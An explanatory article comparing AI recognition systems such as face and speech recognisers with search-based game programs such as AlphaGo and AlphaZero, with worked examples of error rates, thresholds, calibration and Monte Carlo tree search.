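# Perceptual Recognition versus Search and Planning in AI Systems

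## What separates a system that recognises from a system that searches?

A recognition system maps an input, such as a photograph or a recording, directly to an answer, as face recognition software does. A search system, such as a chess computer, generates possible actions, works out what would follow from them, scores the results and then chooses. A driverless car has to do both, since it must identify a cyclist and decide how to get past.

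A border gate that checks travellers' faces feeds each camera image into a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network produces a list of numbers, which the gate's software compares with the lists it holds for known faces. Running an input through the network once is called a forward pass. It takes a fixed amount of computation, so a blurred face takes as much as a sharp one. The software never works out what would happen if it gave one name or another.

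Engineers set the network's parameters through training rather than by hand. They show the network examples, measure how far its output is from the desired output, shift the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) go further in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, writing that AI models learn essentially nothing once they are in use.

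Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. The opening player has 361 possible moves, compared with typically about 38 in chess (Hsu, 2020, *AI and Play, Part 2*). A modern Go program also contains a neural network, which takes the board position as input and has two outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible move before any search, and the value is an estimate of how good the position is for the player to move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the network as (**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where *s* is the position, θ the parameters, **p** the list of move probabilities and *v* the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

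The program could stop there and play the most probable move, but it usually continues. It applies the rules of Go to find the positions that promising moves lead to, runs the network on those positions, does the same for the opponent's replies, and revises its ranking of the moves as the results come in. This is a type of search called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, examined about 80,000 positions a second when it played chess, or nearly five million per move at a minute per move.

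Search needs a model, which is a description of how the world changes when somebody acts. The border gate does not need one. In Go, the rules provide an exact model, but few real situations have one.

### Training and computation are separate questions

The face recogniser and the Go program both learned from data. Saying that the first learned whereas the second reasons confuses how a system acquired its knowledge with what it does when a new input arrives.

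Engineers can train a system on labelled examples, such as photographs with the right name attached, or have a network imitate the choices of human players or another program. They can also let the system generate its own data through self-play, in which it trains on games against itself, or skip training and write the knowledge in by hand. To produce an answer, the system either uses its network directly or searches.

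AlphaGo and its successor AlphaGo Zero acquired their knowledge of Go differently, but both searched before each move. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found good rules of thumb for Go, so the knowledge had to come from machine learning. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from records of human games and then from self-play. AlphaGo Zero used self-play alone.

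Four systems, with two more to fill gaps, sit on the resulting grid as follows.

| Source of knowledge | Answers without search | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples or imitation | Face recognition; the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish 16 |
| Self-play | AlphaZero's network with the search switched off | AlphaZero |
| Mostly hand-written | (none of these) | Deep Blue |

IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the machine's success to, among other things, a chess search engine on a single chip, massive parallel computation and a complex evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. The function drew on chess experts' knowledge, and Deep Blue had no neural network.

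The chess network in the top row comes from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had the search program Stockfish 16 score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, then trained a network to predict the scores. Without searching, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. It is hard to classify as either recognition or search, for two reasons.

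The network's labels came from a search program, Stockfish, and a single copy would have needed about 8,864 days to produce them. Search therefore contributed to the network's play, but before the game began. Dupoux and colleagues ask *when* a system solves the problem of acting well. A planner solves it at the moment of decision, while a system that reacts directly has solved it during training, by compiling experience into a habit. They also treat how a system learns and how it performs inference as independent, although they divide learning into observing and acting.

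The network scores one move at a time, so choosing a move takes around 30 forward passes. This is still not a search under the definition used here, because each pass takes the current position and the name of a move and never computes the resulting position. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that does search, though only one move deep. The program makes each legal move on an internal board and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off. A system searches if it uses a model of consequences, and the number of forward passes is a poor guide to whether it does.

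### Learners, solvers and two kinds of thinking

The best-known statement of the contrast is probably in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018), which describes learners and solvers as programs that both compute a function *f* from an input *x* to an output *f*(*x*). A learner derives *f* from data or experience, and after that computing each output takes little work. A solver has no learned function to apply, so it receives a model along with the particular problem and computes *f*(*x*) for that *x*. A planner, for example, takes a description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

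Geffner illustrates the trade-off with Atari video games, which a learner called DQN and a planner called IW(1) play about equally well. DQN needs a lot of data and training time but then reacts immediately. IW(1) needs no training but computes for about half a second before each move. The same trade-off appears in mazes. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) notes that a solver with a map can plan a route immediately, while a system without a model must explore but can act in a place that nobody has mapped.

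Geffner argues that solvers are more general than learners because a solver accepts any problem that fits its type of model, whereas a learner needs experience of related problems. The drawback is that the problems solvers face are computationally intractable, and methods that guarantee an answer can need time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Geffner also holds that neural networks cannot emulate solvers in general, since their inputs have a fixed size. The chess network may look like a counterexample, but it isn't one: a chessboard always has 64 squares. A puzzle with any number of blocks to stack is harder to fit into a fixed frame. (The mechanism called attention, which Geffner mentions as a proposed remedy, has since loosened this restriction a good deal in language models.)

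A system can be both a learner and a solver, because "learner" describes where a function came from and "solver" describes how a program computes an answer. Geffner, for example, presents AlphaZero as an effective integration of the two. The two labels work well for pure cases like face recognition and Deep Blue, but the grid is better for mixed systems.

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist whom Geffner cites, similarly distinguishes fitting functions from reasoning with models. To find a dog wearing a hat in a picture, one approach represents knowledge about dogs and hats and reasons with it. The other fits a function from pixels to labels and does no reasoning when the function runs. Darwiche argues that the second approach's success shows that some abilities that seemed to require reasoning correspond to functions compact enough to fit to data. But a fitted function lacks a model of the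 mechanism behind the data. In the same way, a driver following a list of left and right turns needs a map to find another route if a road is closed.

Darwiche left open whether a function for playing Go competitively could be small enough to learn without search. The network of Ruoss and colleagues partly answers this question for chess. Without search, it plays at grandmaster level against people, but it still falls short of Stockfish, the program it learned from.

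Geffner likens learners to System 1 and solvers to System 2 in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's popular account of the human mind. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. Recognising a face is a standard example of System 1, and it is used in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026). Geffner adds that System 2 could not exist without System 1, because reasoning is so demanding that something has to steer it towards promising options. AlphaZero's network plays roughly this role in its search.

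The analogy is limited because it again conflates how a system is trained with how it computes. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) begins from nearly the same parallel, likening "model-free" learning, in which a system improves by trial and error without a model, to System 1. It then describes language models in which this kind of training, on mathematics problems, produced step-by-step "thinking" like that of System 2. Roitman calls language models quintessential System 2 machines because they write their answers piece by piece. Yet each piece comes from a forward pass, the same operation the border gate uses, so calling a language model fast or slow does not establish how it learned or whether it searches.

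### Four senses of "reliable"

Whether a system that recognises is more reliable than one that searches depends on what one measures, and different measures can give different results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools. They found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they measured using several properties that a success rate leaves out. Four senses of reliability matter for comparing recognition with search.

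Average-case error is the probability that a system makes a mistake on an input drawn at random from *D*, the distribution of inputs in some setting. Most published accuracy figures are based on this average, which doesn't show how errors are spread across inputs. For example, two face recognition gates could have the same average error, each rejecting one genuine traveller in a hundred. If the first gate's errors fall at random, a second attempt nearly always works, but the second gate might reject the same people every time.

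Behaviour under distribution shift is how a system's error changes when its inputs come from a distribution *D′* that differs from the one it trained on. For example, a network trained on passport photographs may have to work with dim footage from a ceiling camera. Dupoux and colleagues call this domain mismatch and argue that a bigger training set cannot fix it, because real life keeps changing and producing cases that no one has recorded.

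Worst-case performance is how well a system does on the inputs it handles worst within a stated set. Without that set, the term has no clear meaning. For an image recogniser, the set might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by a barely visible amount. For a Go program, it could contain every legal way of playing against it. A flaw that affects one input in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, but an opponent who can find that input can use it every time.

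Deep Blue's designers concluded from their experience with an earlier machine, Deep Thought, that speed alone might not be enough. Their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, describe Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches. In a serious match, human grandmasters learned from the computer's mistakes and steered the game towards its weaknesses. The designers decided that the new machine needed very few weaknesses, all of them hard to exploit.

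Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) defines it as perfect when accuracy equals stated confidence at every confidence level, so that 80 percent of the answers given at 80 percent confidence are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a system gets 90 percent of 600 answers right at 95 percent confidence, and 65 percent of 400 answers right at 60 percent confidence, both gaps are five points. The expected calibration error is therefore five points, even though the system is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

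A forecaster can be well calibrated without being accurate. One who gives every fair coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not help predict any toss. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a separate score for discrimination, which is whether correct answers tend to have higher confidence than incorrect ones.

A search system can be badly calibrated too, because the value it assigns to a position is a forecast of the game's result. In Go, where a game ends in a win or a loss, a value of 0.6 on the scale from −1 to +1 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of winning. If the program wins only half of the games in which it gives that value, those forecasts are 30 percentage points too high, however many positions it examined.

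## How does a recognition system turn a face or a voice into an answer?

A face recognition program finds the face in a photograph (detection), shifts it into a standard position (alignment) and converts it into a list of numbers (the embedding). It then compares the embedding with a stored one to get a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes this sequence in slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of such programs.

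### From pixels to an embedding

Detection and alignment remove differences unrelated to identity, such as the face's position in the picture. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) used five points on each face to crop it to a standard square of 112 by 112 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each square contained 37,632 numbers, which a single forward pass turned into an embedding of 512 numbers.

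Engineers don't decide what each of the 512 numbers stands for, and none of them is likely to be the width of the nose. The system compares faces by the distance between their embeddings. That distance should be small for two photographs of the same person, even in different lighting, and large for photographs of two different people, even in the same lighting.

Training produces this arrangement. At Google, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network on three photographs at a time: an anchor *a*, a positive *p* that shows the same person, and a negative *n* that shows somebody else. For each trio, training tries to reduce a quantity called the triplet loss:

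*L* = max(0, ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² − ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖² + α)

Here *f*(*a*) is the embedding of the anchor, ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² is the squared distance between two embeddings, and α is a margin, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 between the two photographs of one person and 0.6 between the anchor and the stranger. The stranger is farther away, but by less than the margin, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1 and training adjusts the parameters. If the stranger's squared distance were 0.9, the loss would be zero and these three photographs would not change the parameters.

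The loss rewards a network for placing each person's photographs closer to one another than to anybody else's, by some margin. Because the loss doesn't use names, the network can compare people who never appeared in its training data, and an airport can add a traveller to its system by storing one embedding, without retraining. The loss also doesn't train the network to output probabilities, so a similarity of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance that two photographs show the same person.

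Most trios are too easy to be useful, since two strangers picked at random usually look quite different. Schroff and colleagues therefore picked difficult trios within batches of about 1,800 faces. Early in training, the hardest strangers could make the network collapse and give every face the same embedding. With all distances at zero, the loss is only 0.2 per trio, which is less than the loss for any trio in which the stranger is closer to the anchor than the right person is. Choosing strangers who were slightly farther from the anchor than the right person, but still inside the margin, helped prevent this collapse.

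Deng and colleagues objected that the number of possible trios grows much faster than the collection of faces. Their method, ArcFace, gives each person in the training data a central direction and measures the angle between that direction and the embedding of each of the person's photographs. During training, the program adds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to this angle before it calculates the loss, which makes the photograph seem a worse match for the person than it is. To reduce the loss, training has to pull the embeddings of each person's photographs closer together. In their experiments, this worked better than using a margin within trios. After training, they discarded the central directions and kept only the network that makes embeddings.

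The same method works for voices. *On Training Targets and Activation Functions for Deep Representation Learning* (2022) applies the ArcFace loss to speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person.

### The threshold and its two errors

A similarity score means little by itself, because every program has its own scale. Grother gives the scores of four programs for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 program from Idemia gave 6803.72 and a 2025 program from Paravision gave 0.4118, yet both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. A 2014 program from Cogent gave 2521, a score that 48 percent of pairs of different people would reach.

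Testers describe a threshold by the errors it produces. The false match rate is the proportion of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the proportion of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. For example, a test might compare a million pairs of photographs of different people and 1,000 pairs of the same person. If 100 of the different-person pairs match at a threshold of 0.4 and 5 of the same-person pairs don't, the false match rate is one in 10,000 and the false non-match rate is 0.5 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.5 might leave one false match but 20 false non-matches, for rates of one in a million and 2 percent. NIST points out that a very high threshold pushes the false match rate towards zero and the false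 non-match rate towards 100 percent. Lowering both rates at once requires a better network or better photographs.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off, so NIST fixes one error rate and reports the other. From November 30, 2026, developers new to its identification test must first submit a program with a false non-match rate of at most 2.5 percent at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The best programs achieve 0.14 percent on the same images but do much worse on harder photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*.

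Grother describes the threshold as the way a system's owner implements a policy. A bank vault and a theme park could use the same network but turn away very different numbers of people if their thresholds differed.

### One face against a million

A border gate performs verification, or one-to-one comparison, when it compares a traveller with their passport photograph. Police perform identification, or one-to-many search, when they compare a picture of an unknown person with a whole database, or gallery. Although this is called "search", the system that does it is still a recognition system because it only looks up stored embeddings.

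Identification programs can report their results in two ways. For an investigation, the program returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps the eight with the highest scores, and a person reviews them. In what Grother calls "lights out" identification, it returns only the candidates above the threshold, if there are any. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee a usable score. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often ranked first, but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match.

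A false match rate that sounds negligible can cause a lot of errors in a large gallery. Suppose a program makes one false match per million comparisons, and police search a gallery of a million faces for somebody who isn't in it. Each comparison has a probability of 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup> of correctly staying below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, all million of them do so with probability (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 37 percent. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

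1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 percent.

When the gallery is small, multiplying its size by the false match rate gives nearly the same answer as the full formula. Grother describes a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats, again at one false match per million comparisons. Each visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering a false match, so the casino gets about five false alerts a day. If one real cheat came in each week, the staff would deal with roughly 35 false alerts for every true one.

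The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the gallery grows. To cut the risk in the million-face search to one in a thousand, the owner would need a false match rate of about one in a billion. At that threshold, the program would miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

Treating the comparisons as independent is a simplification, because they all involve the same photograph. A blurred picture may resemble many entries at once, so false matches may cluster in a few searches. The average would still be one false match per search, but fewer than 63 percent of searches would contain any. The risk also varies from person to person. For someone whose false match rate is one in 100,000, the same calculation gives a more than 99.99 percent chance of at least one false match.

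The formula doesn't apply to every program. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* notes that a significant minority do not treat a search as a series of separate comparisons. Some of these adjust their scores so that gallery size doesn't affect how often a search produces a false match.

### From a recording to a sentence

Recognising what somebody says differs from recognising who is speaking, because the answer is a sequence of words whose length the program doesn't know in advance. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is a well-known example. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio, with transcripts that were not always accurate, and the variety of this material made it robust to noise and accents.

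Whisper first turns the sound into a spectrogram, which is effectively a picture with time along one side and pitch along the other. According to *On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations for "In-the-Wild" Cross-Task Downstream Speech Applications* (2023), the program takes 16,000 samples of the sound per second and measures the energy at different pitches in 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. So ten seconds of speech becomes about 1,000 columns of the picture.

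Two networks then take over, and *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes their work as two formulas. The encoder converts the spectrogram *A* into a representation *h* = *E*(*A*), which resembles a face embedding except that it follows the recording through time. The decoder produces the text in pieces called tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. For the token in position *i*, it calculates the probabilities

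*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *P*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *y*<sub><*i*</sub>, *h*, *c*),

where *y*<sub><*i*</sub> is the text so far and *c* is a short prompt that specifies, for example, whether to transcribe or translate.

The decoder draws on the preceding words as well as the sound. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, describes the decoder as an audio-conditional language model and suggests that it may account for part of Whisper's robustness. If a cough covers a word, the preceding words may be enough for the decoder to fill the gap correctly, but they may also lead it to supply a word that nobody said.

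Whisper's arrangement is still common, though the kinds of encoder and decoder vary. Among the open-source systems on the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), some use a complete language model as the decoder. A separate encoder may not be essential. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) removes most of it and passes the spectrogram to a language model after light processing, but accuracy fell notably when training data were limited.

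The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

To calculate the word error rate, a tester finds the smallest number of word changes that would turn the system's transcript into a correct one. *S* is the number of words the system replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100 percent because a system can add any number of words.

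The word error rate does not account for meaning. If a speaker says "do not turn left here" and the system writes "do turn left here", it has omitted one of five words, so the error rate is 20 percent. Writing "don't turn left here" keeps the meaning but scores 40 percent, because it replaces one word and omits another. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) criticises the measure for this strict matching, which can penalise even a difference in capital letters. Testers often standardise spelling and format before scoring, as *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) does. That paper also counts characters instead of words for Chinese, which has no spaces between words.

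### Why beam search is not planning

The decoder supplies probabilities, and the program still has to choose the words. If it always takes the most probable next word, it can end up with a less probable phrase overall. Suppose somebody says "ice cream", and the decoder gives "I" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "ice" 0.4. The most probable word after "I" is "scream", at 0.3, while "cream" follows "ice" with a probability of 0.9. Taking the most probable word each time produces "I scream", with a total probability of 0.15, even though "ice cream" has a total probability of 0.36.

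Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several partial transcripts. At each step it extends all of them, multiplies the probabilities and keeps the most probable few. The recogniser in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* keeps three transcripts.

Beam search explores branching sequences, as the search in a Go program does, but it has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine where each move leads and who has won. It ranks the network's own guesses, all based on one encoding of the recording, without checking them against anything else. If the encoding has lost the difference between "fifteen" and "fifty", a wider beam cannot recover it, and the program will choose whichever number the decoder scores as more likely in that sentence.

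### What the design leaves out

A recognition system doesn't calculate the consequences of its answer, so it gives two photographs the same similarity score whether a match would open a locker or lead to an arrest. False matches have led to arrests in Michigan and New Jersey. The seriousness of a mistake affects the answer only through the threshold for a match, which someone chose beforehand.

Recognition systems use no more computation on hard inputs than on easy ones. One version of FaceNet needs about 1.6 billion arithmetic operations for any image, and the smaller of two ArcFace networks took 8.9 milliseconds per face. Speech recognition takes more computation as the transcript gets longer or the beam gets wider, but a mumbled sentence takes no more than a clear one that produces the same number of tokens. A bigger gallery of faces usually means more comparisons, but the system doesn't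 analyze any face in more detail.

A recognition system produces an answer unless a rule lets it return none. An embedding network that turns a face into 512 numbers will do the same with a photograph of a teapot, and some face in the database will always be the nearest match. Grother puts the false alarm rate at 100 percent when a program returns a fixed number of candidates and the person is not in the database. A human reviewer then has to reject every candidate.

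A threshold lets the system return no answer, but users can lower it. Grother gives the example of a search in the style of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, that returns nothing at a threshold of 45 and two leads at 42. A quality check can also reject a poor photograph and prompt for a new one. For speech, OpenAI trained Whisper to detect whether a recording contains a voice, so that it need not produce a sentence from silence.

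## How does a search system choose a move?

In a board game, a search system explores possible futures that form a game tree. The current position is the root, every legal move is a branch to a new position, and the branches divide again with every reply until the game ends.

With the whole tree in memory, a program could choose perfectly by working backwards. It would mark each finished game +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, then assume that both players always take the branch that is best for them. The true value of a position *s* for the player to move is then

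*v*\*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [−*v*\*(*s*<sub>*a*</sub>)],

where *s*<sub>*a*</sub> is the position after move *a*. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other. This calculation is called minimax.

Go is far too large to search exhaustively. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, or roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible sequences. Its figures for chess give roughly 10<sup>124</sup>. Many sequences lead to the same position, but even examining each position only once would take too long. The full board has about 2.1 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, according to *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* (2023). A computer that examined a billion billion positions a second would need about 10<sup>152</sup> seconds, and the universe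 is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old.

Exact solutions to Go exist only for tiny boards. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved boards of up to 30 points, compared with 361 on the full board. The 5 by 5 board took 16 minutes. To prove a win, their program needs to find only one good move for the winner at each turn, but it must consider every legal move by the loser. The result can depend on a detail of the rules. On a 4 by 7 board, Black wins all 28 points if the rules ban only the immediate repetition of a position, but wins by 12 if they ban repeating any earlier position.

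On the full board, a program has to rely on an estimate. It can make the search tree shallower by stopping partway down a branch and estimating who is winning, and narrower by concentrating on plausible moves. AlphaZero's network supports both methods by producing a value, which estimates who is winning, and a policy, which indicates which moves are plausible.

### One cycle of the search

Monte Carlo tree search starts with only the root and adds one position at a time. The name comes from older programs that evaluated a position by playing semi-random games from it to the end and averaging the results. AlphaZero uses its network's value instead. Its search repeats a cycle of selection, expansion, evaluation and backup, called a simulation.

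In selection, the program starts at the root and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that it has not evaluated yet. At each position along the way, it takes the move *a* with the highest score under this rule, which appears in slightly different notation in the paper on AlphaGo Zero by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

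score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

- *Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move *a*, from the point of view of the player choosing the move.
- *P*(*a*) is the policy, the network's probability for the move before any search.
- *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move from this position.
- *N* is the number of times the search has visited the position itself.
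- *c* is a constant that sets how much weight the second term gets.

*Q*(*a*) favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network recommends and the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries others.

Expansion adds the new position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move. Evaluation runs the network once on that position, which yields a value for the position and a policy for its legal moves. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the actual result instead.

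Backup carries the value back along the path to the root. Every move on the path gets one more visit and a new average. For example, if a move has averaged 0.2 over three visits and the new value is 0.6, its average becomes (3 × 0.2 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.3. The sign flips at every step, so a position worth 0.4 to White counts as −0.4 in the averages for Black's moves.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits at the root, which is usually but not always the move with the highest average value. Silver and colleagues chose visit counts for AlphaGo because they are less sensitive to outliers. A move with one visit and a value of 0.9 may score that high because of a single bad estimate, whereas a move with 500 visits has been selected over the alternatives 500 times. If the most visited move and the highest-valued move differed, AlphaGo searched for longer. After the opponent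 replied, it kept the part of the tree below the new position and discarded the rest.

### A search that overturns the network's first choice

Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network's policy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Whenever the search tries A, the value that comes back is −0.2, and for B it is always +0.3. Let *c* be 1, and let *Q* be 0 for a move without visits. *N* starts at 1, because the program evaluates the root before it tries any move. (In the AlphaGo Zero paper, *N* is the sum of the moves' visits, so it starts at 0 and all three moves would begin with a score of zero.)

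| Simulation | √*N* | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A |
| 2 | 1.414 | 0.224 | 0.424 | 0.141 | B |
| 3 | 1.732 | 0.320 | 0.560 | 0.173 | B |
| 4 | 2.000 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.200 | B |
| 5 | 2.236 | 0.471 | 0.468 | 0.224 | A |
| 6 | 2.449 | 0.290 | 0.484 | 0.245 | B |

The first simulation goes to A because the policy gives it the highest probability. A's score then drops to −0.2 + 0.6 × 1.414 / 2 = 0.224, and B overtakes it. By the fifth simulation, A's bonus has grown enough to put its score 0.003 above B's, so the search tries A again. After six simulations, B has four visits, A has two and C has none. The program plays B, although the network gave A twice the probability of B.

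The search has never visited C, so the result would be the same even if C were a winning move. If the search continued, C would tie with A for the highest score on the 16th simulation and get its first visit then or on the next one. With a policy probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, C would need more than 90,000 simulations before its first visit, because B's score never falls below 0.3 and C's would be only 0.001 × √*N*.

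*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) notes that, given unlimited time, this kind of search converges to the minimax value in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Any real search stops long before that and can overlook an important line of play, which may have contributed to AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol.

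A longer search can also change which move the system chooses. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues show the search tree from one of AlphaZero's games against the chess program Stockfish as it grows from 100 simulations to a million. The search explored pushing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually pushed one to d5.

### How self-play trains the network

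In the example, the search corrected the network's preference for A. Self-play uses such corrections as training data. The network starts with random parameters, so its first games are random too, and the program then repeats three steps:

1. It plays games against itself, running a search before every move.
2. For each position, it records how the search divided its visits among the moves and, once the game is over, who won.
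3. It adjusts the network to predict both records from the position alone, and plays the next games with the adjusted network.

Training reduces this loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + λ‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result for the player to move (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's value, π<sub>*a*</sub> is the share of visits that went to move *a*, and *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the network's policy for that move. The last term is a small penalty on large parameters θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. For AlphaGo Zero, λ was 0.0001.

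In the six simulations above, the shares π are 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 0 for C. The network's policy of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives a middle term of about 0.97. Matching the shares exactly would give the minimum, about 0.64, so training shifts probability from A to B. If the network valued the position at 0.1 and the player to move went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training raises the value.

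The loop makes progress because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone. Once the network has learned to imitate the search, the next search starts from a better policy and better value estimates, so it can find stronger moves again. Silver and colleagues relate this to policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a way of acting and improving it.

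The search's choices rest mostly on the network's own values, so they are not independent evidence. If the network overrated a certain kind of position, the search would steer towards it and training would reinforce the error. The result *z*, which comes from the rules of the game, can correct such an error, but only if it shows up in the program's own games. This limitation left Go programs weak against some unfamiliar opponents.

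A second problem is that move C gets a target of zero even though the search never examined it, so training would make the search even less likely to visit C next time. To prevent this, the program mixes random noise into the policy at the root during self-play, with a weight of 25 percent in AlphaGo Zero. If all the noise fell on C, its probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.325, and the search would try it on the second simulation. For the first 30 moves of each game, AlphaGo Zero also picked moves at random in proportion to their visits, which gave the network a wider range of positions to learn from.

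In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations to choose each move. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It was late to master ladders, which are long chases across the board, even though they are among the first things people learn about Go.

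### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind published papers on four programs built around this kind of search. Each one dropped something its predecessor had relied on.

AlphaGo relied heavily on human games. Its developers trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from an internet Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57 percent of the time. They improved a copy of this network through self-play, then trained a value network to predict who would win when the improved copy played itself. During a search, AlphaGo judged a position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast game played from that position to the end. In October 2015, it beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none.

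The improved policy network beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games, yet AlphaGo searched better with the original. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players choose a variety of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the improved network to find the single best move. The selection rule makes this plausible, because a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one move leaves the others in the same situation as move C. The best policy for playing without search is therefore not necessarily the best one for guiding a search.

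AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games because, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in DeepMind's announcement, human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. It also dropped the rollouts and the hand-designed descriptions of the board, and it merged the two networks into one. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

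To find out what the human games had contributed, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3 percent of moves in professional games, while the self-play network predicted 49.0 percent. But the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first day of training, so the network that better predicted expert moves did not produce the stronger player.

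AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in a 2017 preprint and a 2018 journal article, removed most of the design specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change the game, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from each position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero did not use it. AlphaZero also allowed for draws, and it used the same network design and nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

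AlphaZero played a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won 91.2 percent of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61 percent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. The same method worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

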